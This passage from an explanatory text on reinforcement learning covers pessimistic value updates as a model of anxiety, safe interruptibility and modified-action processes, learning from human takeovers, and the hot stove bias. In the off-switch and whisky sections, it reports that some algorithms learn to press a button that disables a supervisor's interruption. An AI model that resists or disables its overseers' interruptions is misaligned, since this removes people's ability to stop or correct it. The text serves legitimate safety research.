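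Zorowitz and colleagues express this belief with Gaskett's rule. Their simulated agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, but it computes the estimates as if it will sometimes take the worst action later. The belief is false whenever w is below 1, because the agent never takes the action it rates worst.

The first simulation uses an open grid with one square worth +10 and another worth −10, and a discount factor of 0.95. At w = 1, every square except the harmful one has a positive value, even those next to it. This is because the maximum in the Q-learning rule uses only the best next action. The reward's value spreads back from square to square, but the harm's does not, since the best action is always to step away. At w = 0.5, negative values spread outwards from the harmful square. At w = 0, they spread further, and the agent's path bends away from the harm.

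A simple corridor shows how the spread works. It has three squares in a row, with a harm worth −10 to their left and a reward worth +10 to their right, and the agent can step left or right. The table gives the value of the best action in each square.

| w | Next to the harm | Middle | Next to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.03 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.75 | 10 |
| 0 | −9.03 | −8.57 | 10 |

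At w = 0.5, the agent next to the harm can step away to the middle square, but the rule then gives equal weight to continuing towards the reward and turning back towards the harm. These cancel out, so stepping away is worth 0. At w = 0, the agent in the middle square values stepping right at −8.57, even though this lets it collect the reward of 10 one step later. It still steps right, because it values stepping left at −9.5. But if it could end the attempt for a reward of 0, it would do that instead and never reach the 10.

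Zorowitz and colleagues use a similar simulation to suggest how anxiety might lead to depression. At w = 0.6, negative values spread across a grid as the agent learns, until it no longer expects to reach the reward and stops acting. Anxiety often precedes depression in the same person, but the simulation shows only that the rule can produce such a sequence.

### The balloon task

In the balloon task, a participant earns money with each pump of a virtual balloon, can cash out at any time, and loses the accumulated money if the balloon bursts. More anxious people tend to pump less and cash out earlier, according to two studies that Zorowitz and colleagues cite. In their own simulations, with balloons likely to burst at around 8 or 16 pumps, agents with w = 0.6 also cashed out earlier than agents with w = 1, and agents with w = 0.2 cashed out earlier still.

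A balloon that always bursts on the fourth pump illustrates the reason. Each of the first three pumps earns the agent 1, and the burst takes back all 3.

1. After three pumps, cashing out adds 0 and pumping costs 3, so every agent cashes out.
2. After two pumps, one more pump earns 1 and leads to that last choice. At w = 1 the agent assumes that it will cash out there, so the pump is worth 1. At w = 0.6 the pump is worth 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−3) = −0.2, and the agent cashes out now. At w = 0.2 it is worth −1.4.
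3. After one pump, another pump is worth 0.92 at w = 0.6, so that agent continues. At w = 0.2 it is worth 1 + 0.8 × (−1.4) = −0.12, and that agent stops.

The three agents cash out after three, two and one pumps. All of them know when the balloon will burst and would make the right choice at the last moment. The pessimistic agents stop early because they don't count on making that choice.

### Why avoidance can outlast the belief

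Zorowitz and colleagues also suggest why anxiety so often returns after treatment. Therapy may correct a person's belief about how they will act later without changing the estimates they learned under the old belief.

In the two-path example, this amounts to raising w from 0.95 to 1 while the stored estimate for Ledge stays at −6.95. Like the SARSA learner after exploration ends abruptly, this learner keeps taking Detour and corrects the estimate only if something forces it back onto the ledge. Before the change to w, it would not have corrected the estimate however many forced visits it made.

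The correction takes longer when the learner turns away well before the danger. Suppose the choice at the start comes five moves before the ledge, with nothing to decide in between. Each update uses only the estimate for the next square. Even with a step size of 1, the first crossing corrects the last square before the ledge, the second corrects the one before that, and the estimate at the start doesn't change until the fifth. A learner free to choose would have gone back to Detour after each of the first four crossings.

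This explanation works only for a learner that stores its values and updates them through experience. A learner that plans afresh, working out the consequences of each action from what it knows about the world, would calculate −2 as soon as w became 1. People seem to do both. Zorowitz and colleagues see promise in the idea that anxious symptoms arise mainly in explicit planning, for example when someone dwells too much on what could go wrong. If so, correcting the belief should quickly correct the plans, and the slow recovery would need another explanation.

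It also matters whether the pessimism is in the stored values or in the way the learner chooses among them. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separated the two for a different kind of pessimism, meant to protect a learner from an attacker who could falsify what it observed. The learner kept a set of the states it might really be in and chose the action with the best worst-case value over that set. They trained one learner with this worst-case reasoning in its update target and another with the ordinary Q-learning target, then tested each learner's values with both a worst-case and a greedy choice rule.

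Most of the protection came from the worst-case choice rule. On the small grid, this rule was also too cautious when there was no attacker, because the learner could rarely narrow the possible states to one. An operator who knew no attacker was present could remove that caution at once by switching to greedy choice with ordinary values. This wouldn't work with Gaskett's rule, because the learner already chooses greedily and the pessimism is in the values.

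### How well the model fits people

The model's central belief is correlated with anxiety. Zorowitz and colleagues cite studies in which anxious people judge future threats as more likely than others do and are less confident that they can deal with them. In patients with various anxiety disorders, a stronger sense of control is associated with a reduction in symptoms. These are correlations, so feeling less anxious might also make people feel more in control. But they suggest that a person's pessimism can change, unlike a fixed w.

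The balloon results fit the model, but a simpler explanation is that anxious people mind losses more. When a balloon bursts unpredictably, anyone who gives extra weight to losses should stop early. The two explanations lead to different predictions when a danger is fully avoidable. If the penalty for falling from the ledge were 1,000 instead of 100, a learner with w = 1 would still value Ledge at −2, because it assumes that it won't fall. At w = 0.95, the value would drop to −51.95. Greater sensitivity to punishment increases the effect of pessimism about later actions, but it can't by itself make a learner avoid a danger that it expects to handle.

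An experiment by Fung and colleagues (2019) comes closer to separating them. Participants collected points while a virtual predator approached and had to decide when to flee. Slow predators left time for further decisions about when to escape, while fast ones attacked at once. Participants who were more anxious fled earlier from the slow predators but not from the fast ones. Zorowitz and colleagues take this as support, since their rule distorts a choice only when later choices matter. A general dislike of being caught should have made anxious people flee earlier from both. I think this is the strongest human result for the model, though it comes from one task.

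In a planning task, the best route sometimes starts with a large loss, such as −70, and makes up for it with a large gain. People tend to avoid such routes, and in some studies those with more symptoms of anxiety or depression avoid them more. Huys and colleagues (2012) proposed that people stop thinking a route through once they see the large loss. Under the pessimistic rule, people instead consider the later gain but doubt they will make the choices needed to collect it. Zorowitz and colleagues suggest varying only what follows the loss to test these explanations. A larger gain should make no difference if people stop thinking at the loss, but it should make them choose the route more often if they are pessimistic.

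Other researchers treat uncertainty as central to anxiety and have found that anxious people have trouble judging how quickly their surroundings are changing. Zorowitz and colleagues consider this work compatible with theirs, because a person could also be pessimistic about how the world will respond or what situation they are in, with much the same effect on behaviour. This makes the general idea harder to refute, because avoidance alone doesn't show what a person is pessimistic about. Someone who avoids parties may doubt their own social skills or expect other people to be hostile. The model also leaves out learning differences that researchers have found in tasks with a single choice and no later steps, so it can't be a complete account of anxiety.

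Avoidance also persists when someone has too little experience of a situation to know it is safe. Guided visits could help distinguish this from a pessimistic belief. If a few safe visits end the avoidance, lack of experience is the likelier cause. If the person is just as reluctant after each safe visit, a pessimistic belief is more plausible. But the person might also learn from the visits that they can cope, which would change the belief itself.

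The model's most distinctive prediction is that pessimism can weaken or reverse the preference for free choice. People tend to prefer an option that leads to a further choice over one that doesn't, even when the average rewards are the same. Q-learning produces this preference because it values a choice by the highest of its noisy estimates. Suppose the estimates for two equally good options are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The higher of the two averages 0.5 and the lower averages −0.5, while the estimate for a single option averages 0. The pessimistic rule gives the higher estimate weight w and the lower one weight 1 − w, so it values having the choice at 0.5w − 0.5(1 − w) = w − 0.5. The preference should therefore weaken as w falls and reverse when w is below 0.5.

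Zorowitz and colleagues found a weaker preference in simulations of 1,000 agents at each of three levels of pessimism, and left testing this in people to future research. Such a test might easily miss the effect, because the advantage of having a choice falls only from 0.5 to 0.45 at w = 0.95, which is enough pessimism to keep the two-path learner off the ledge for good.

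## When someone or something else changes the learner's actions

The action a learner carries out isn't always the one it chose. A supervisor may take over the controls, or a damaged motor may turn the wrong way. Some update rules make the learner avoid places where this happens, while others don't take it into account. Either can be a mistake, depending on why the action changed and whether such changes will continue.

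### Whisky and gold

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) designed a small task in which the learner can impair itself. The learner walks across a grid six squares wide and three high to reach gold, which brings a reward of 50 and ends the attempt. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward. Walking over a flask of whisky on the way adds 5, but it also raises the exploration rate to 0.9 for the rest of the attempt, so the learner then moves mostly at random. Drinking lowers the total reward if it makes the trip more than five steps longer than walking round the flask.

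Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an improved version of the deep Q-network, on this task for a million steps. It drank the whisky when trained with the Q-learning update, but learned to walk round the flask when trained with the SARSA update. Q-learning values the situation after drinking as if the learner would go straight to the gold, so the whisky appears to add 5 to the total reward with no later loss. SARSA's target includes the random steps that follow drinking. The Q-learner could observe whether it had drunk the whisky, so it had the information to value the two situations differently.

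Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several real steps before adding an estimate of later rewards. Leike and colleagues switched this feature off because, with three real steps in the target, the learner quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Random wandering affects those three rewards, even if the estimate added to them assumes the best next action.

### Interruptions during training

In the whisky task, the learner should take the changed actions into account, but when a person changes the actions, it can be better for the learner to ignore the changes. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less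 than sorting a box indoors, so the robot learns to stay inside even though the designer wanted it to fetch boxes.

The same thing can happen in the two-path example. Suppose the ledge offers a third action, Retreat, which gives −8 and ends the attempt. Half the time, a supervisor makes the learner retreat, and otherwise it goes Forward. Without exploration, being on the ledge is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−8) = −4.5. SARSA therefore values Ledge at −5.5 and takes Detour, which is worth −4. Q-learning still values Ledge at −2, because Forward is the best action on the ledge whether or not the supervisor allows it.

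Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it learns to act in the way that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. It should neither avoid nor seek interruptions. They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, during which the learner follows the supervisor's rule and the world works as before.

Their proof for Q-learning is short. The target uses the highest estimate in the next state, so it doesn't matter who picks the next action. The estimates converge to the same values as without interruptions, as long as the learner still tries every action infinitely often in every state. A supervisor who always steps in at the same place could keep the learner from doing so. Orseau and Armstrong therefore limit the probability of an interruption to θ, which rises towards 1 as training goes on. If both ε and 1 − θ shrink like 1/√n, where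 n counts the visits to a state, their product shrinks like 1/n, which is slow enough for the learner to keep trying every action, as an exploration rate of c/n was in the convergence theorem for SARSA.

Ordinary SARSA fails because its target uses the next action actually taken, even when the supervisor imposes it. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a two-state example in which the best policy is worth 2. The better option leads through a state where the supervisor interrupts at least half the time, so SARSA learns to choose an option worth 1.8. Their simple fix, Safe-Sarsa, draws the target's next action from the learner's own policy, regardless of what the supervisor makes the learner do.

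Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted attempts from the record is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For example, if a supervisor steps in only when the learner is about to fall, the remaining attempts will make the ledge look safer than it is.

Leike and colleagues tested interruptions in another small world. The shorter route to the goal crosses a square that, half the time, stops the learner for the rest of the attempt. A longer route crosses a button that disables the interruption. Rainbow with the Q-learning update ignored the button, as the theory predicts, while A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to press it.

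### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put interruptions and impairments into one framework. An ordinary decision process specifies the states, the actions, how each action changes the state, the rewards and the discount factor. Their modified-action version adds a rule for how the learner's policy π turns into executed actions:

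$$\dot\pi(a\mid s) = P_A(a\mid \pi, s)$$

Here P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that action a happens in state s when the learner's policy is π. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy. They call the policy that the learner's body actually follows the empirical policy, written π̇. With the supervisor on the ledge, a learner whose virtual policy is always to go Forward has an empirical policy of going Forward half the time and retreating half the time. The same framework can describe a worn-out motor, a filter that blocks dangerous actions or the effect of the whisky.

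SARSA's target depends on the next action, a′. Usually it makes no difference whether that is the action the learner chose or the one it carried out. Once the two can differ, SARSA splits into two algorithms:

- **Virtual SARSA** samples a′ from the learner's own policy, even if a different action then happens. This is the same remedy as Safe-Sarsa.
- **Empirical SARSA** uses the action that actually happens.

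In the interrupted two-path example, virtual SARSA values Ledge at −2 once exploration has faded, and empirical SARSA values it at −5.5.

Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual SARSA both converge to the optimal values for the environment in which nothing changes the learner's actions. The conditions are much like those of the earlier convergence theorem for SARSA, except that each action must be executed infinitely often, not just chosen. Choosing ε-greedily doesn't guarantee this, because a supervisor can block an action no matter how often the learner chooses it.

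Empirical SARSA converges under similar conditions, but only if there is a stable set of values for it to reach. Langlois and Everitt give an example where there isn't one, with three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 1 ends the attempt with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with −2, and action 3 gives 1 and lets the learner choose again. A supervisor forces action 2 only if the learner's policy is certain to choose action 3.

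1. If the learner always chooses action 1, the supervisor does nothing. Action 3 is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the learner should switch to it.
2. If the learner always chooses action 3, the supervisor forces action 2 at the next step. Action 3 is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so the learner should switch back.

Mixing the two doesn't help, because any chance of action 1 keeps the supervisor away and makes action 3 the better choice again.

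Even when its values settle, empirical SARSA accounts only for changes to later actions and chooses the current action as if it will happen. Langlois and Everitt show this in a one-step task with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where choosing an action more often makes it less likely to happen. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA always chose the action worth 1 and averaged −0.46. An evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and favours those that earn the most, averaged 0.55 by mostly choosing the action worth −1.

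### The target matters more than the label

Langlois and Everitt also ran the four algorithms on the off-switch task and on a smaller version of whisky and gold, four squares wide and two high. Moving at random does less harm on a small grid, so they made the whisky's effect stronger. After the learner drank, a random move replaced its chosen move 90% of the time, and 80% of those random moves went down or left, away from the gold. Each algorithm had 15 training runs of 100 million steps according to the main text, but 10 runs of 10 million according to the appendix. The final policies agreed across the runs of each algorithm.

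| Algorithm | Next action in the target | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best-rated one | Yes | No |
| Virtual SARSA | One drawn from the learner's own policy | Yes | No |
| Empirical SARSA | The one that happens | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | None, since it compares total rewards | No | Yes |

Virtual SARSA was less steady than it appears in the table. On the off-switch task, individual runs moved back and forth between the two behaviours, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to the fixed step size they used for that task.

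Leike and colleagues explained their whisky result by the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt conclude that knowing whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy isn't enough to predict how it responds to changed actions. Virtual SARSA samples its next action from its current policy, as on-policy algorithms do, yet it behaves like Q-learning.

To predict what a learner will do, we need to know which next action its target uses, not just whether it is on-policy or off-policy. Virtual SARSA could be called off-policy here, because the behaviour policy includes the supervisor's actions and virtual SARSA values a different policy. But an off-policy learner can also allow for changed actions. The β-pessimistic rule is off-policy, and it values Ledge at −6.95 because its target gives some weight to the worst next action.

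### Ignoring interruptions means ignoring damage

None of the four algorithms does what the designers wanted in both tasks. The algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because the same feature of their targets causes both behaviors. Suppose the two-path learner has a fault that turns Forward into Step-off 5% of the time. If Q-learning treats the fault as it treats the supervisor, it again values Ledge at −2. That value is right once the supervisor leaves, but a learner with a permanent fault will earn an average of −6.95 each time it takes Ledge.

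A designer can get both cases right by choosing which action to record. If the designer records each of these falls under Step-off, the action that happened, the estimate for Forward stays at −1. If the designer records them under Forward, the action the learner chose, the estimate drops because the fault is now treated as part of how the world responds to Forward. Q-learning then takes Detour, as it did when gusts of wind caused the falls.

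The designer should therefore record the outcome under the executed action when a supervisor temporarily changes what the learner does, and under the chosen action when a lasting fault does so. Langlois and Everitt note that this method works only if the change depends on what the learner chooses in its current state, and not on the rest of its policy.

Which action was recorded also mattered in the off-switch experiment. Rainbow ignored the interruptions only after Leike and colleagues changed it to learn from the executed action (up) instead of the one it had proposed (left). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends learning from the executed action when a safety module replaces a dangerous one. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording the proposed and executed actions separately during a human takeover. A designer who has both can decide later which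 changes the learner should ignore.

A learner should prepare for some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that its operators stop at two o'clock every night. The robot shouldn't resist, but it should leave its work in a state where stopping does little harm. A learner that ignores interruptions completely won't do this, and Orseau and Armstrong leave the problem open.

Good behaviour in these tasks doesn't show that a system has the right values. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the tasks to four language models without training them on the tasks or describing the goal. All four scored close to the maximum on whisky and gold. On the off-switch task, one model appeared indifferent to being stopped, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect.

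### When the interventions end

Suppose the supervisor in the two-path example leaves after training. Q-learning and virtual SARSA already value Ledge at −2, which is now correct, and keep taking it. Empirical SARSA still values Ledge at −5.5, so it takes Detour and never returns to Ledge to correct the estimate, as happens when exploration ends abruptly. With a step size of 0.1, six uninterrupted visits to Ledge would raise the estimate to −3.86, above Detour's value.

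However, ignoring the supervisor reduces the learner's reward during training. A learner that prefers Ledge earns −5.5 per attempt, compared with −4 for one that takes Detour. The lower reward is worth accepting only if the interruptions will eventually stop, or if the designer wants the learner to keep taking the ledge path despite them.

Interventions can also leave a learner too confident. Suppose the supervisor lets the learner go Forward but replaces every attempt to step off with Forward. Step-off never happens, so if the learner records executed actions, its estimate for Step-off stays at the starting value of 0. This is higher than the −1 for Forward, so the learner will step off the first time nobody stops it. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA have this problem. The convergence proofs rule it out by requiring some falls during training, which the supervisor is there to prevent.

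Empirical SARSA can be too confident even if it has learned that stepping off carries a penalty of 100. With ε fixed at 0.1 and the same supervisor correcting its random mistakes, it values Ledge at −2, but that value depends on the corrections. If the supervisor leaves and exploration continues, Ledge is worth −6.95.

### Robots that learn from human takeovers

Human takeovers are a common source of training data in current robotics. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one widely used system, HIL-SERL, which stores a human's corrections both with its demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) follows the same approach for assembly robots, treating takeovers as ordinary off-policy data and testing the robot without them. The takeovers also add experience of the situations that matter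 most, such as a part getting stuck during insertion.

People's corrections aren't always good enough to copy, though. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress had stalled, and their corrections were often worse than what the trained robot would have done in the same situation. A target that used the human's next action would build those weaknesses into the values of earlier actions. Q-OIL instead draws the next action from the robot's own policy, as virtual SARSA does.

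Q-OIL also gives the robot a bonus for the human's corrective actions, to encourage it to explore in that direction. The bonus could teach a robot to seek interruptions. In the two-path example, a bonus of 10 for retreating would make Retreat worth 2 and Ledge worth 1, so the learner would walk onto the ledge to be pulled back. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two sets of estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices, while the other leaves it out and is used to estimate what comes next. The bonus therefore can't spread to the actions that led to the takeover, and its influence fades as takeovers become rare. In simulation and on real robots, the success rate was 10–50% higher than with competing methods.

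A similar problem arises when a robot learns from the outcome of a whole attempt. If a human rescues the attempt and it succeeds, rewarding every step would reinforce the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) therefore credits the outcome only to the steps the robot takes after the human hands back control.

Other methods use takeovers as a warning. According to Teegavarapu and colleagues, an earlier method, RLIF, treats them as negative feedback. If the reward itself includes a penalty for takeovers, even Q-learning will learn to avoid the places where people intervene. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a robot hand to predict when its operator will take over, and they use the prediction to steer its policy away from those situations. They leave the prediction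 out of the value target so that the operator's habits can't change the estimated rewards.

Yin and colleagues then tested the hand with takeovers switched off. It picked up an irregular toy brick in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 23 for a similar method without the predictive model. It completed the longest task, which was to open a drawer, place an object inside and close it, in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 12 for the other method. Each result comes from a single training run with one operator, and the comparison tests the whole predictive model, not just the takeover warning.

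The warning still shapes the trained policy after the operator has gone, even though the value estimates don't include it. In these experiments, the operator took over only when the hand was about to drop something or leave its workspace, so those situations were worth avoiding. If a nervous operator took over too early, the robot could learn to avoid situations it would have handled well.

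## The hot stove effect: bad first experiences that are never corrected

Bad luck alone can make a learner too cautious, even without a nervous operator, a pessimistic rule or any random actions of its own. Suppose someone tries a restaurant on the one night when the food is poor and decides not to go back. Their opinion is too low, and it stays too low because they never eat there again. If the food had been unusually good that night, they would have gone back and found out that the restaurant is ordinary.

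Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March offered the effect as another explanation for why people and organisations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change. Both may seem this way simply because they repeat what has worked and stop learning about what hasn't, rather than because they prefer safety.

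The SARSA learner that never retries Ledge also fails to correct its low estimate, but that estimate was accurate while the learner explored. In the hot stove effect, the estimate can be wrong from the start, and the effect can occur even when the action leads to no further choices.

### A second try only after a good start

Suppose an option's payoff is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner tries the option once. If the result is positive, it tries the option a second time and averages the two results. If the result is negative, it does not try the option again and keeps the first result as its estimate.

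Half of all learners start with a positive result, which is 0.798 on average. Their second result is 0 on average, so their final estimate averages 0.399. The other half start with a negative result, −0.798 on average, and stay there. The average over all learners is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.399 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times(-0.798) = 0.199 - 0.399 \approx -0.20$$

The option is worth 0, and the learner averages its results correctly. The error arises because the learner tries the option again only after a good first result, which halves overestimates on average but leaves underestimates unchanged. As a result, 62.5% of learners end up with a negative estimate: the half whose first result was bad, and another eighth whose second result was bad enough to outweigh a good first one.

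Giving every learner more data would prevent this, and so would stopping every learner after one try. Individual estimates would be further off in the second case, but they would average 0.

The learner doesn't have to avoid the option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of a firm that prefers graduates of one university but hires a few from another when it can't fill its posts. It still learns about the second university, only more slowly. Suppose a learner tries an option k times, then h more times if the average so far is positive and l more times if it is not. With payoffs that average 0 and have standard deviation σ, its final average is off by

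$$-\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

on average. Setting k = 1, h = 1 and l = 0 gives the −0.20 from before. With two tries at first, then ten more after a good start and one more after a bad start, the error is −0.14, and 59% of learners end up below 0. As long as the learner keeps taking some samples, the error disappears in the long run. It becomes permanent only when a bad start ends the sampling.

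The harm is easier to see when the variable option is the better one. Suppose its rewards average 0.5, again with a standard deviation of 1, and the alternative always gives 0. The learner keeps choosing the variable option while the average of the rewards it has received from it is above 0, and gives it up for good if that average falls below 0. About 31% of learners give up after the first try, and 47% eventually do. If the standard deviation is 2, the share that eventually gives up rises to 69%. An observer who saw learners avoiding an option because its rewards vary might well conclude that they dislike risk, although they only compare averages.

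Denrell shows that the bias also arises in learners that give extra weight to recent results, such as those with a constant step size. *Predator or provider?* models how wild animals learn whether to flee from people. In the model, giving more weight to recent encounters made the animals more likely to avoid people if any people were dangerous. Once the animals avoided people completely, they couldn't learn to stay. Whether avoiding everyone is a mistake depends on the danger, since a few hunters may be reason enough to do it.

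### How far the downward bias extends

Many ways of collecting data have this effect. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, consider anyone who chooses repeatedly among several options and uses past results to decide what to sample next. They prove that the expected average of every option, after any fixed number of rounds, is at or below its true value if two conditions hold:

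- **Exploit.** If the learner would choose an option with a low average, it would also choose it with a higher average, everything else being equal.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the learner doesn't choose an option, that option's past results have no influence on which of the others it chooses.

With only two options, the condition on exploitation is enough. The average is exactly right only if the number of times the learner samples the option doesn't depend on that option's results.

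The theorem covers greedy and ε-greedy choice and several more careful methods, so exploration by itself doesn't remove the bias. The bias affects the options that win as well as those that lose. Suppose two options each succeed half the time. The learner tries both once and gives the third try to the one that did better, or to option 1 if they tie. The expected value of the observed success rate is then 43.75% for each option, instead of 50%. In a clinical trial that sends more patients to treatments that look promising, the observed averages would understate the effect of every treatment.

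Exploration can reduce the bias. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a method that favors rarely tried options soon had an almost unbiased estimate of the best option, because it kept sampling that option. A greedy method sometimes got stuck on a worse option, and its estimate of the best one stayed too low. Analysts who can't change how the data were collected can use a separate set of samples, if they have one, or a statistical correction that Nie and colleagues propose.

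Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the size of the bias:

$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(\text{average},\,N)}{E[N]}$$

Here N is the number of times the learner tries the option. If a higher average tends to go with more tries, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. In the normal example, the covariance is 0.299 and the learner makes 1.5 tries on average, which again gives a bias of −0.20.

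The formula also allows upward bias. If someone tries an option that succeeds half the time and stops at the first success, shorter records have higher success rates, and the average recorded rate is 69%, not 50%. Picking the winner also biases estimates upward. If two options are both worth 0 and the learner tries each once, the better result will average 0.56. Shin and colleagues therefore call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, since the theorem holds only when the option and stopping time are fixed in advance. A learner can easily overrate its favourite option while underrating those it has dropped.

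Even a learner that reasons perfectly about probabilities is subject to the hot stove effect. Suppose the true values of many options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each result adds noise with the same standard deviation. A Bayesian learner combines its results with this knowledge, so it allows for luck when it discounts a single bad result. Denrell proves that any such learner's beliefs are right on average. But if it tries an option again only when its belief is positive, about 58% of its final beliefs will be below 0, although only half of the options are. The beliefs still average 0 because those above 0 are, on average, further from it than those below.

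### Beans that nobody tries again

People behave much as this account predicts. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) had participants play BeanFest, a computer game about beans that are good or bad for the player. Fazio's *BeanFest* describes beans that range in shape from circular to oblong and have 1 to 10 speckles. Whether a bean is good or bad depends on its type, so circular beans with few speckles might be good and another type bad. Players have to select a bean to find out what it does.

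Participants learned the bad beans better than the good ones. Players who wrongly think a bean is good select it and discover their mistake, so the mistakes that last are mostly about good beans that players avoid because they believe they are bad. Participants also generalised more strongly from bad beans than from good ones, so their negative beliefs spread to new beans.

Fazio and colleagues tried several ways of getting players to approach more beans, but the difference in learning disappeared only when they also told players the value of the beans they had avoided. If the difference arose because people remember bad experiences better, this extra information should not have removed it.

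### Learning traps

Each bean always has the same effect, so the players' mistakes didn't come from unlucky draws. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015), Rich and Gureckis point out that researchers had generally described the hot stove effect using a single option with random payoffs. Rich and Gureckis were interested instead in a mistake about which features of a situation matter. In *The limits of learning* (2018), they define a learning trap as a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience.

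Slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) describe the experiment using packages. Participants repeatedly decide whether to open a package. Opening a blue, square package loses 1 point, opening any other package earns 1, and leaving a package closed earns 0. Suppose a participant opens a blue square, loses a point and blames the colour. They then leave all blue packages closed, including the blue circles, which are worth opening. Every package they open earns a point, as they expected, so further experience seems to confirm the false rule.

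If the four combinations of colour and shape are equally common, avoiding everything blue earns 0.5 points per package, compared with 0.75 for the correct rule. Opening everything would also earn 0.5. A participant who follows the false rule misses a point on every blue circle, but never finds out because they don't open those packages.

Participants who saw only the results of the packages they opened tended to attend to one feature, while those who saw the results of all packages tended to attend to both. The amount of experience was not the problem, since people learned the correct rule from the same number of packages when they saw every result.

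This kind of trap is easy to leave, because trying a single blue circle would reveal the mistake. When payoffs are random, though, one more try only halves the error on average, and may even increase it. Children may be less likely than adults to fall into such traps. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that in three experiments using an approach-avoid task with a learning trap, preschoolers and early school-age children explored more than adults and learned the task's true structure better. Exploring can lose points, so an adult who wants a high score may have a reason to stop early.

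### When people see what they missed

Showing people the payoff of the option they didn't choose, called the forgone payoff, removes the cause of the hot stove effect, because they get the same information whichever option they choose. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, showed forgone payoffs to 110 people over 100 rounds of choice, with at least 25 people on each of four tasks. In one task, the safe option always paid 0, while the risky option paid 1 with probability 0.9 and lost 10 otherwise, for an average of −0.1.

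Right after losing 10 points on the risky option, people chose it again 67% of the time, compared with 78% after a gain. In the twenty rounds after a loss, they were most likely to choose it in the third. Over the whole task they chose it 71% of the time, although it was slightly worse than the safe option. Everyone in this experiment saw the forgone payoffs, so we can't tell from it how much seeing them changed behaviour. But the results do show that a large loss needn't lead to lasting avoidance.

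Another task reversed the payoffs. The risky option lost 1 point with probability 0.9 and paid 10 otherwise, so it was the better choice, worth 0.1 points on average. People chose it only 28% of the time, even though they had as much information about it as 100 rounds could provide. Horowitz and Plonsky explain both results by a tendency to give rare events too little weight. Persistent avoidance is therefore not enough to diagnose the hot stove effect. If people keep avoiding an option when they can see what they are missing, the problem is how they use the data.

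### Other people's results and other people's choices

Another person can supply the missing payoffs. In the example with the normal distribution, suppose a learner whose first result is bad then sees one result from a friend who tried the same option. The learner now averages two results whether its first was good or bad, so the bias of −0.20 disappears. This works as long as the learner sees the friend's result whether or not the friend likes the option.

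It also matters whether learners share their payoffs or only their final estimates. If 1,000 learners follow the original rule and report their final estimates, the average will be about −0.20, and asking more learners won't correct it. If they report every payoff instead, the roughly 1,500 payoffs will average about 0. This is because learners with a good start contribute twice as many payoffs as the others, whereas each learner reports only one final estimate.

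Online reviews bring the bias back, because people usually review only what they have bought. A few bad early reviews put buyers off, so few new reviews arrive to correct them. Denrell concludes that average ratings can stay too low. One customer's bad luck, once shared in a review, can then keep many people from trying the product instead of putting off only that customer.

Denrell argued in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) that opinions of people can go wrong in the same way. We tend to avoid people who made a bad impression on us, so the impression lasts. If we have to keep meeting someone, such as a colleague or neighbour, later meetings can correct a bad first impression. Someone could therefore end up with a better opinion of their own group than of outsiders, even if both groups behave alike and the person judges every meeting fairly.

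In *Interdependent Sampling and Social Influence*, Denrell and Le Mens (2007) applied this reasoning to people who influence each other's choices. Suppose Ana and Ben have each been to a restaurant once, separately, and that meal quality follows the same normal distribution as before. They will go back together if either of them liked it.

1. If Ben liked it, they go back whatever Ana thought. Her good and bad first impressions both get a second meal, and her final opinion averages 0.
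2. If Ben disliked it, they go back only if Ana liked it. Her bad first impressions stay uncorrected, and her final opinion averages −0.20.

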